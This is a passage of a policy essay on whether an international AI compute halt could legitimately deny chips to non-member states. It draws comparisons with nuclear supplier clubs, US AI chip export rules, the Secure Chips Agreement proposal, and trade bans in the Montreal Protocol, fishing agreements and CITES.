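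Governments also disagree about whether the UN is the right place to discuss AI. On 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, and the United States and the European Union objected. Only about two-fifths of the UN's members supported even this limited draft.

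The two-member council in the November draft by Scher and colleagues would leave out far more states than the NSG does. MIRI's other draft would let any state join and vote, so a government that stayed outside could no longer say that others had excluded it. A government might still worry about how the rules would change after it joined. NAM has that worry about small modular reactors, a new type of nuclear plant. It said in May 2026 that the arrival of these reactors should not create "new benchmarks" for access. A halt body would probably have to lower its compute limits as training methods improved, so a state deciding whether to join would want a say in later limits as well as the first.

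### The cost to development

Cambodia told the UN that interrupting the exchange of technology could slow development everywhere, especially in poorer countries. Cuba said that between April and December 2020 it could not obtain 32 pieces of equipment and supplies for producing and testing COVID-19 vaccines, and it put the American embargo's cost to its health sector at $198.3 million. It also reported that the IAEA had trouble buying equipment for its Cuban projects because American companies could not sell it. These are the Cuban government's own estimates, and they concern an embargo that one country imposes under its own laws. They are evidence that losing access to suppliers can harm a country, but not that the clubs caused Cuba to lose that access.

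The suppliers deny that the clubs do such harm. Australia told the UN there was no evidence that cooperation in a club had ever led a supplier to refuse an export for peaceful purposes. That claim is too strong, because Russia withheld rocket-engine technology from India after the United States invoked the missile guidelines, even though the engines were for launching satellites.

The NSG makes a more careful claim. In a 2022 document that Maletta and colleagues quote, it said that "few NPT parties" had been refused items on its lists, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. This may well be true, but the group publishes no data on approvals and refusals that outsiders could use to check it.

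The European Union does publish figures on refusals. Its members refused 813 licences for dual-use exports in 2022. The refused sales were worth roughly €1 billion, or 0.04 per cent of the EU's total goods exports of about €2.6 trillion. That share is so low partly because the total includes goods such as cars and wine. The EU does not break refusals down by type of item, so the figures do not show how many involved nuclear equipment.

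Counts of refusals also leave out sales that nobody tried to make. An exporter that expects a refusal may not apply for a licence, and a buyer who has heard of earlier refusals may plan a less ambitious project. A long wait can end a deal that officials would have approved eventually. The price of a refused item also doesn't measure what the buyer loses, because a missing part worth €50,000 can hold up a whole laboratory. Researchers could learn more by asking exporters which sales they had abandoned, or by comparing similar projects in countries with and without easy access.

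China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs responds to the low percentages by pointing out that the controlled goods are the most advanced ones, which poorer countries need to catch up. It adds that most refused applications come from developing countries, but gives no figures. Maletta and colleagues, however, cite recent studies in which countries that adopted export controls also traded more in high technology. The controls may have reassured suppliers, or governments may have adopted them because they already expected this trade to grow.

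The suppliers' main defence is that they refuse a sale only when they see an unacceptable risk that the goods will end up in a weapons programme. A halt body could not say the same, because it would refuse chips to non-members whose intentions nobody doubted, including chips for hospitals and weather forecasts. It could limit the harm by exempting small clusters or by offering non-members supervised access to computers elsewhere. But it would have to admit that some harm remained and argue that the danger justified it.

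### Double standards and other motives

Pakistan's complaint about the Indian waiver is the clearest example of the charge of double standards. Maletta and colleagues think critics should direct much of their anger at individual governments, because the NSG does not decide on licences or restrict particular countries. That is fair for ordinary refusals, but the members agreed together on the waiver, which named India.

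A halt body would be under pressure to make exceptions, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did for India. MIRI's online draft allows exceptions to the training limits, and a large holdout could demand one as a condition of joining. The body would be easier to defend if it set out in advance what a state must do to earn an exception and granted one to any state that qualified. Under that rule, the Nuclear Suppliers Group would have had to offer Pakistan the same terms as India.

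China makes the broadest accusation about motives. In 2022 it told the United Nations that certain states were using non-proliferation as a pretext to block technology in fields including AI and semiconductors, and were trying to turn the clubs into a new COCOM, Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor. American officials have partly confirmed this. According to Maletta and colleagues, they described export controls as one way of staying ahead in key technologies. The officials also gave a military reason, arguing that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" passes civilian advances to its army.

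A government may want to protect its companies and also have good reason to fear what a buyer would do. But a buyer who knows about the commercial motive will want someone else to check the security reason. China also has its own interests. Several governments see its campaign at the UN mainly as an attack on American chip controls, and China itself is keeping India out of the NSG.

A halt that stopped American companies from training larger models would cost them a great deal, so it would be hard to dismiss as a scheme to help them. But it could still preserve their lead. Outsiders would have more reason to believe the danger was real if the leading states gave up some of their advantage and let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

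### The votes in the General Assembly

Since 2021 China has gathered these complaints into a series of General Assembly resolutions on peaceful uses. The Assembly adopted the first that year by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, the second in 2022 by 94 to 53, with 28 abstentions, and the third in 2024 by 105 to 53, with 24 abstentions. Support rose by 27 votes while abstentions fell by only eight, so most of the net gain came from states that had not voted in 2021. China worked hard for these votes, including at a summit in Beijing in September 2024, where 53 African countries promised to support the resolution.

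Some members of the clubs voted for the resolutions. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and South Africa, all NSG members, supported all three. Brazil abstained in 2022 and voted in favour in 2024, while Argentina first abstained and later voted against.

India had faced refusals from the NSG for decades, but it did not support the 2024 resolution. It voted against the paragraph about undue restrictions and abstained on the resolution as a whole, according to the United Nations committee report of the same title, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024). By then India belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group. Membership may have changed its view, but its rivalry with China explains the votes at least as well.

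The Assembly criticized the suppliers more harshly in 2024 but asked less of them. In 2021 and 2022, it had noted with concern that undue restrictions "persist". In 2024, it called them "undue and increasing", condemned "unilateral coercive measures" and objected to attempts to impose such measures through the clubs. In 2022, it had said that the clubs should be open to all states, but in 2024 it asked only that they be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates".

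The 2024 text also made a smaller change that may matter as much. Under the earlier text, according to the Chinese ministry's summary, the clubs were to place no restrictions on technology that developing countries need for peaceful purposes. In 2024 this became "no undue restrictions", which the suppliers can easily accept because they deny that theirs are undue. China also stopped calling for a new universal regime. The only new step in the 2024 text is "formulating guiding principles as appropriate".

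The Assembly returned to the subject at its 81st session, in autumn 2026. Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026) reported that its disarmament committee had approved China's draft on 31 October, Beijing time. 万 and 曹 (2026) reported in *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* that the full Assembly adopted it on 4 December. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, welcomed the large number of votes in favour but gave no count. He linked the resolution to AI's rapid development and a widening technological gap between rich and poor countries, and criticised export controls that build a "technological iron curtain". The 2024 text had mentioned neither AI nor chips.

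These votes do not create a customary duty to sell. Customary law depends heavily on the states with the most at stake, and the 53 opponents in 2024 included the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, home to many of the most important makers of chips and chip-making equipment. The votes are better evidence of what outside governments think of the clubs. If a group of exporters announced a chip embargo now, a majority of governments would already have voted against something similar.

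### NAM's own rule for outsiders

The Non-Aligned Movement supports some refusals to trade with outsiders. In the same May 2026 statement that called for freer exports, it demanded a "total and complete prohibition" on nuclear transfers to states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty whose facilities lack safeguards. It wanted suppliers to enforce this "without exception or further delay".

A week earlier, the Non-Aligned Movement had stated a stricter rule, under which a non-party must accept full safeguards and join the treaty before any nuclear cooperation. India could not buy a reactor under that rule even if it opened every plant to inspectors. The movement says the treaty already contains this rule, but Article III makes safeguards the condition of supply and does not require a buyer to join. The conference ended that month without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led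 Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026), so the parties endorsed neither version.

India and Pakistan belong to NAM, but only members that have joined the treaty issued these statements. Those members gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, and they resent suppliers who offer similar benefits to states that did neither, which is consistent with their complaint about double standards. Regional politics is also a factor, since they single out Israel in the April statement and demand that it join the treaty and accept safeguards.

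States that joined a compute halt could feel the same way. A government that had given up large training runs would be angry if exporters kept selling chips to a neighbour that had not, and it might insist on an embargo. NAM's position therefore gives some support to advocates of a halt who want to refuse supply to non-members. The difference between the two versions of that position would matter to a state that let inspectors into its data centres but would not sign because it objected to the council. That state could buy chips if only inspection was required, but not if membership was required too. Requiring membership would put more pressure on the state to sign, but would provide no new information about its clusters.

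NAM wants governments to deal with proliferation through universal, non-discriminatory agreements negotiated among many states. An agreement that the United States and China drew up between themselves would not meet those conditions. A halt that began with two members would also leave 191 other UN members outside it. Refusing chips to all of them would impose on most of the world a rule that NAM supports against only the four states it counts outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

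## AI chip controls and the states subject to them

The United States already decides which countries can buy the most advanced AI chips, using its own export law, without a treaty or the buyers' consent. Dozens of governments are now subject to these controls, and their reactions are the best available guide to how states outside a compute halt would respond to an embargo.

### How American law reaches chips made abroad

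The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, began the controls on 7 October 2022 and aimed them at China. According to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), they covered advanced chips, computers containing those chips, and some of the equipment used to make them. The bureau later described the purpose as keeping China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage".

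TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so controls on goods leaving the United States would have missed them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security therefore uses the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to some foreign-made goods. Roughly, the rule covers a foreign-made chip that meets two conditions. The chip must be powerful enough to be on the American control list, and it must be made using certain American software or technology, or in a factory whose essential equipment came from such technology. Chip designers rely on American software and TSMC relies on American machines, so nearly every advanced AI chip meets the second condition. A Taiwanese firm may therefore need permission from Washington to sell a Taiwanese-made chip to a Chinese buyer, even if no American takes part in the sale.

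American law also applies to a chip after its first sale. If a company in Malaysia resells a server to a buyer in Indonesia, the sale counts as a re-export and may also need a licence. A sale between two companies in the same foreign country may need one too.

The pacta tertiis rule concerns treaties, so it does not limit these controls, which are one country's laws. The limits come from the law on jurisdiction, which requires a state that regulates conduct abroad to have a real connection to it, such as the nationality of the people involved or a threat to its own security. Lawyers have long disputed whether it is enough that a product was made using American technology. In June 1982 the Reagan administration forbade European companies to supply a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Community called this contrary to international law, Britain and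 France told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban that November.

Few governments have openly defied the chip controls. American officials cannot seize a server in Kuala Lumpur, but they can put its owner on the Entity List, which cuts a company off from many American goods. Being listed would usually cost a chipmaker or data centre far more than losing one customer.

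The controls have grown as companies found ways around them. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if its speed and the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips both exceeded set limits, so NVIDIA sold China versions with slower connections. In October 2023, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped using connection speed as a test and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to prevent resale to China. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought more foreign chip-making equipment under American law, but exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which had adopted their own controls. A government could therefore spare its companies from the American rule by passing a similar law.

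### Country tiers and chip caps

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, his administration greatly expanded the controls with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into tiers. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* lists 18 countries in the first tier. These were Taiwan and close allies such as Japan and Germany, and they could import chips almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could get almost none. Most of the world fell in between, including India, Brazil, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and 17 members of the European Union.

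Each country in the middle tier had an allocation of 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this is 990 × 16, or about 15,840, so the allocation came to roughly 50,000 H100s. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its allocation. Approved companies could import more under separate limits, and small orders, such as those from universities, needed no licence.

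The diffusion rule is the closest any government has come to writing worldwide compute caps into law. None of the 18 countries in the first tier belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement. The United States set no cap on itself, and it required American cloud companies with the broadest approval to keep at least half of their AI computing in the country. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the rule would protect AI technology from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). NVIDIA replied that the rule would do nothing for American security, but this is weak evidence because the company stood to lose sales. Governments in the middle tier could still reasonably ask why the rule treated Poland, which was in their tier, as a greater risk than Spain, which was in the first.

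The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply. Governments in the middle tier had not consented to the caps and had no say in their removal. According to Mondaq, the bureau also warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, "risks violating" American export law. It reasoned that Chinese companies had probably made these chips with American technology and without a licence. So a country that could not get enough American chips might also face American penalties for buying Chinese ones.

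### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and formally repealed the diffusion rule. It deals with Chinese companies renting computing power in other countries' data centres, a practice that earlier controls on the chips themselves had not clearly covered. It has no country caps.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that this threshold equals about 750 H100s. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about sixteen days. Systems that only recommend products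 or content are exempt.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Libya, Eritrea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the embargoed countries. The United States restricted arms sales to these states for reasons unrelated to AI, but a Congolese company that wanted to rent a large cluster would come under the same rule as a Chinese one.

The rule can also apply to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre later starts serving a restricted customer at this scale, its owner needs American authorisation even though the chips have not moved, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule puts a legal duty on the owner and does not provide a way to switch the chips off, but it brings export control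 closer to regulating what a foreign company may do with its own property.

Even American lawyers doubt how far this power extends. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously said renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the new rule. Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written.

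The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau says the risk of diversion is higher than normal. Four of the five belong to the Non-Aligned Movement. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or a presidential adviser. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The exemption may exist because the US government can more easily punish these companies for breaking the rules, but it also means that Microsoft can equip a data centre near Kuala Lumpur more easily than a Malaysian company can.

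The bureau also threatens governments directly. It will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions or a lower status under American export law. In David Miller's terms, refusing a licence is mostly prevention, while threatening a country's other exports unless it polices its data centres is coercion.

To enforce the rule, the bureau relies mainly on suppliers' records and their checks on customers. If a data centre will not identify its customers, officials will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Requiring chips to confirm their location would be stricter. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require such checks on exported AI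 chips.

### Pax Silica and China's controls

In December 2025 the United States also launched Pax Silica, a group of friendly countries focused on the AI supply chain. By June 2026 the participants included Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, India and the United Arab Emirates, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said then that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

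The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed on 15 November 2026, put more emphasis on restriction. The text, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls protecting sensitive technologies a shared endeavour and reaffirms cooperation in enforcing each country's own rules. It proposes working groups but contains no common control list or conditions of supply, so Pax Silica is not yet a supplier club like the NSG. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Taiwan, where TSMC is based, did not sign the declaration.

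*Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings" in AI. But China has written rules with a similar reach. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Rare earths are metals used in magnets and chip-making equipment, and China refines most of the world's supply. China planned to review applications case by case if the materials were for advanced chips or for AI with military uses. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, China suspended the rules for a year, before the 0.1 per cent threshold had taken effect.

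If both governments enforced such rules, a chipmaker in a third country might need approval from Washington because of its machines and from Beijing because of its materials. A halt council of these two countries would combine those powers. Today a buyer that one refuses can sometimes turn to the other, but it would lose that option if they agreed.

### How affected governments responded

Malaysia has more to lose than most states. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and within days its trade minister told operators to follow the American rule. Its second finance minister said "We will comply", while trade officials opened talks with Washington. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that Malaysia also promised to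 tell data centres not to host or serve companies on an American blacklist, although it disputed that one of the three supposedly Malaysian companies on the list was Malaysian. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the restrictions would reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case it considered. Losing access to American chips altogether would presumably reduce growth much more.

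Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the country does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against businesses that use Singapore to evade them, and would help American officials carry out checks. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of NVIDIA's revenue in 2025 figures but used only 1 per cent of the chips. Wong said most of the rest went to other countries without entering Singapore. The gap therefore does not show that companies smuggled the chips to China, although Singapore's police had already begun investigating several firms over suspected false declarations. Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that the country took its "international reputation seriously".

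Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration about a day before the rule named it as a diversion risk. Israel signed too, yet Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for one of the rule's easier routes to having advanced chips made. Signing did not protect either country from a restriction that Washington wrote alone. In Singapore, the rule will mostly affect those who want to own chips, including research institutes and national AI projects, according to an adviser quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. Those who rent from an American cloud company should be less affected.

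When the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica in January 2026, its minister Saeed Al Hajeri said that membership "gives you access and seats on the table" and that the access came "in a very structured way" (The National, *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative in a boost to AI goals*, 2026). Holland & Knight's summary of the November rule still lists a licence requirement for the Emirates, with an exception for transactions among certain preapproved entities.

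India has joined the suppliers, as it did with the older clubs. The diffusion rule would have capped its chip imports, but by June 2026 it had joined Pax Silica, and in November it signed the declaration. It is not among the five countries that now need licences. India has a large market and long experience of being denied technology, and its government evidently thought it better to join the suppliers than to organise the buyers against them.

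None of these governments accepted that the United States had a right to make rules for them. They promised to comply, negotiated over the details and sought better access to chips. By Besson's standard for consent, Malaysia's promise is weak evidence of legitimacy, since Washington had threatened countries that failed to stop evasion. A halt body could probably get similar compliance from states that need imported chips, but it should not expect the same from China, which responded to years of controls by building its own chip industry.

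### What developing-country groups have said about AI

In a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 8 October 2025, the Non-Aligned Movement (2025) said it wanted the UN's disarmament bodies to deal with military AI, with all member states taking part "on equal footing". It expressed grave concern about any attempt to connect AI to the command of nuclear weapons. It also cautioned the Security Council against continuing to set legislative requirements for states, which a Council resolution ordering a compute halt would do.

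A week later, the Non-Aligned Movement's foreign ministers adopted the *Kampala Declaration* (2025), which does not mention AI. They asked for technology on favourable terms and an end to unilateral coercive measures. They also wanted any binding agreement on information technology security to be based on consensus among all states.

The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a separate statement on AI governance at its Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025. Its leaders wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance and better access to the technology for developing countries. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, had similarly called for open and non-discriminatory scientific development at its 2023 summit in Havana. Neither the BRICS statement nor the Kampala Declaration takes a position on a pause.

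These governments' silence should not count as opposition. Few of their countries have companies that train the largest models, so they may have seen no reason to take a position. They have demanded an equal say and access, so they might accept a cap if it came with a vote and a guaranteed supply of smaller chips.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes turning the present controls into an international agreement. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards and check whether states met them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would refuse to supply large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield bases this model on the safeguards condition in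 Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

He expects governments to build this up gradually. They would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owners in a registry, which could begin with reports from six companies, including NVIDIA and TSMC. Each holder would then be responsible for passing the chip on properly, and random audits would look for diversion. Later chips could verify their location, limit how many other chips they connect to, or stop working unless they receive regular approval. In the last stage, suppliers would withhold chips from states that stayed outside the agency's system.

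A small group of suppliers could make an AI chip embargo work. Belfield notes that each dual-use nuclear item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Buyers also cannot rely on stockpiled chips for long, because new generations quickly make old ones uncompetitive, so there is good reason to expect an embargo to keep a country away from the frontier. An embargo would do less to enforce a fixed cap on training, since enough old chips can still reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

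For an outside state, the agreement's main improvement over today's controls is that a state refused chips could change its rules, pass the inspection and then buy them. Belfield says this would apply even to China. He recognises that critics might call the agreement arrogant and say it divides the world unfairly, as they have said of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it. He replies that American controls already affect the whole world and will probably continue, so the agreement should be compared with them rather than with free trade.

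That answer makes a persuasive case that the agreement would be an improvement, but not that it would be legitimate. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, so the suppliers would also set the standards and judge the buyers. The condition is also not entirely clear, because he sometimes describes it as compliance with safeguards and sometimes as participation in the system. NAM's two rules for nuclear trade differ in the same way.

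Under the agreement, members would accept monitoring and give up training runs they judged excessively risky, but they could go on building larger models, so it would not be a compute halt. Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies build the largest models together. A state refused chips would fall further behind its suppliers, who would cite safety as the reason for the refusal.

### Telling a halt from an embargo

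American politicians openly say they want to stay ahead in AI. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, committee chair John Moolenaar said the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". The rule also cites the risk of cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. A compute halt would require American companies to train smaller models, which neither protecting that lead nor reducing those risks does, and this gives the halt a claim to legitimacy that the present controls lack.

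To a buyer, however, the two could look identical. A Malaysian university whose supplier is refused a licence cannot tell from the refusal what companies in California are doing. To find out, the Malaysian government would have to look at whether the supplier countries also restrict their own companies.

Under the November rule, the licence requirement depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so the same chips in the same building may need a licence for a Chinese tenant but not an American one. That makes much more sense if the fear is that China's army will use the results than if the fear is that any developer might lose control of a powerful model. A rule based on the second fear would measure the amount of computation and apply the same limit to everyone.

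Governments could also watch for exceptions. In December 2025 Trump said he would let NVIDIA sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds. A supplier may sensibly trade a commercial advantage for money, but payment does not make a dangerous training run safer. If a halt body sold exemptions, or traded them for tariff concessions or minerals, outsiders would have good reason to doubt its account of the danger.

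Even if the rules were equal on paper, other states would need to know whether the suppliers obeyed them. Satellites can find a large data centre and estimate its power use, but they can't show whether it is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. The November draft by Scher and colleagues would put American and Chinese inspectors at the sites, so Malaysia or Brazil would have to trust the two governments with the most to gain from hiding violations together. Inspectors from countries without large AI companies would be more convincing. They would also need to start work before the embargo, because suppliers can refuse a shipment in a day, while outsiders might need months to confirm that the suppliers had stopped their own training runs.

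## Treaties that restrict trade with non-parties

Several environmental treaties, like US chip controls, use trade restrictions to put pressure on non-parties. The United States can change its controls at any time, but the treaties' terms are public in advance, and a non-party can usually avoid the restrictions by acting as members do.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Factories used CFCs in refrigerators and aerosols, so a country outside the protocol could have profited by taking over production that members gave up. Negotiators wrote Article 4 to prevent this. The UN Environment Programme's *Control of trade with non-Parties* gives the article as later amended.

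Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing the main CFCs from non-parties by 1990 and to stop exporting to them by 1993. Members also listed products that contain these chemicals, such as refrigerators, and each member that did not object to the list had to stop importing those products from non-parties. They considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. The article also tells members to discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making the chemicals and forbids new subsidies for such exports. Equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals, or for developing substitutes, is exempt from those two rules.

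The most important exemption for a halt is in paragraph 8, which lets members trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties determines that it fully complies with the protocol's limits and trade rules, and if it has submitted data to show this. A state can therefore keep its trade without joining. The original text, printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), exempted only imports from such a state. The amended version also exempts exports to it.

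The parties applied this exemption to Colombia in 1992, according to UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol*, and Colombia joined about a year later. A ten-member compliance committee also examined the data that non-parties submitted.

A state can also be a party for one chemical and a non-party for another. When members added chemicals in London in 1990, states that had accepted the 1987 limits could decline the new ones, but they risked losing trade in those chemicals. States that had not ratified the London changes could avoid the new trade ban by declaring full compliance and supplying data by 31 March 1993, according to a circular from the Global Atmosphere Division, a government office.

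### How much the bans did

By 2009 every UN member had joined the protocol. The trade bans probably helped, but in 1990 the parties also agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' costs of compliance. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million and promised to add $80 million if China and India joined. Both countries had demanded money. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, shortly before the ban on products containing CFCs took effect, so their decisions are poor evidence of what the bans achieved alone.

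Countries that received no money from the Montreal Protocol's fund are better evidence that the threat of losing trade mattered. One often-cited example is South Korea, which exported refrigerators, cars and electronics and joined in 1992 without drawing on the fund. Taiwan could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state. It also got nothing from the fund, but it phased out CFCs on much the same schedule as industrialised members. Both had large export industries to protect, so the trade threat very likely influenced them. Two cases cannot show how large the effect was elsewhere. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes by then, which made compliance cheaper for everyone.

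Membership figures alone would exaggerate the effect of the Montreal trade bans. Nearly every state has also joined the UN's 1992 climate convention, which has no trade ban against non-parties, though it requires much less of most members. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the Montreal bans worked mainly as a threat, because once most countries had joined, the rest had too much to lose by staying out. A threat that works this way is rarely carried out, so there are few sanctions to study.

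Because so few companies make AI chips, threatening to cut off non-members' supply could put more pressure on them than the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did. But states would also lose more by complying with a compute halt. A country that gave up CFCs could buy another refrigerant and still have refrigerators, whereas no other product does what a large AI cluster does. Denying chips to non-members therefore may not bring them in as easily.

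### Fishing rights for states that follow the rules

Ships of every state may fish on the high seas, beyond any country's waters, so if some states limit their catch of tuna, others can catch what they leave. The *Agreement for the Implementation of the Provisions of the United Nations Convention* (Centre for International Law, 1995), usually called the Fish Stocks Agreement, addresses this problem through regional organisations that set catch limits.

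Under Article 8, only states that join the regional organisation or agree to apply its rules have access to the fish those rules cover. Any state with a "real interest" in the fishery may join, and the organisation may not set terms of participation that exclude it or discriminate against it. Under Article 17, a state that neither joins nor agrees to apply the rules must still cooperate in conservation and must not license its ships to fish for the stock. Members are to share information about ships from these states that fish for the stock, and take lawful measures to deter them.

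These articles can be consistent with the rule that a treaty cannot bind outsiders. Article 17 covers states outside a regional organisation, but those states may have accepted the restriction in advance by signing the Fish Stocks Agreement itself. A state that has joined neither is harder to bind. The law professor Erik Franckx examined whether the agreement creates a framework for binding even such states to regional measures. The agreement's defenders can point out that the law of the sea already required states to cooperate in conserving high-seas fish, so the agreement made an existing duty more specific. Governments have no comparable duty to cooperate in limiting AI training.

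The agreement entitles a new member to a place in the organisation but not to any particular share of the catch. When members decide its share, they must consider the state of the stock, existing fishing and the needs of coastal communities and developing countries. A latecomer to a depleted fishery might get very little. A halt body with a fixed amount of supervised compute to allocate would face the same problem, and a poor country might reasonably ask whether the early members had already divided up the compute.

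The agreement also extends to "fishing entities", a term the negotiators chose largely with Taiwan in mind. Members must ask these entities to cooperate, and an entity's benefits from the fishery are to match its commitment to the rules. A halt body would need a similar arrangement, because Scher and colleagues would allow only parties to have chip factories, as well as chips. A strict reading of that rule would forbid Taiwan to run its own factories unless the drafters found a way for it to take part.

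Some fishing organisations have enforced their limits by restricting trade. In 1996 the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas recommended that its members stop importing bluefin from Belize, Honduras and Panama, whose ships were undermining its limits. Panama joined in 1998, and the commission lifted the ban on Panamanian bluefin in 1999. That year it also recommended a similar ban against Equatorial Guinea, which was already a member. Taking action against a member made it easier to defend the earlier bans as a response to overfishing rather than a penalty for staying out. But shipowners could avoid the bans by registering their boats in another country, and AI companies might move to another country for the same reason.

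### Wildlife permits from outside the treaty

CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, requires permits for trade in the plants and animals it lists. For trade with a state outside the treaty, Article X allows but does not require members to accept "comparable documentation" issued by that state's officials, provided it substantially meets the convention's requirements.

CITES's *Resolution Conf. 9.5 (Rev. CoP16)* recommends that members require a non-member's trade document to identify the species and its origin and to carry the stamp and signature of a competent authority. For exports of species on the two main lists, the document should also certify that the specimen was not obtained illegally and that a scientific institution has advised that the export will not endanger the species' survival. Members should accept a non-member's documents only if the non-member has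 sent in up-to-date details of its authorities within the last two years.

The parties tightened these conditions because smugglers were routing goods through states outside the treaty. For the most endangered species, members are supposed to allow trade in wild specimens with non-members only in special cases, such as when it benefits conservation, and only after consulting the convention's secretariat. For less endangered species, a member that suspects a non-member's exports are harmful should first consult that state's authorities and may then reject its permits.

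So the required proof depends on how much damage a false document could do. The body overseeing a halt could likewise accept a government's word about a few chips and ask for much more proof about a large cluster. It should be wary of copying the system further, because a customs officer can check a parrot against its permit, but nobody can tell what a chip computed last month by looking at it.

### Why the American turtle rule failed and then passed

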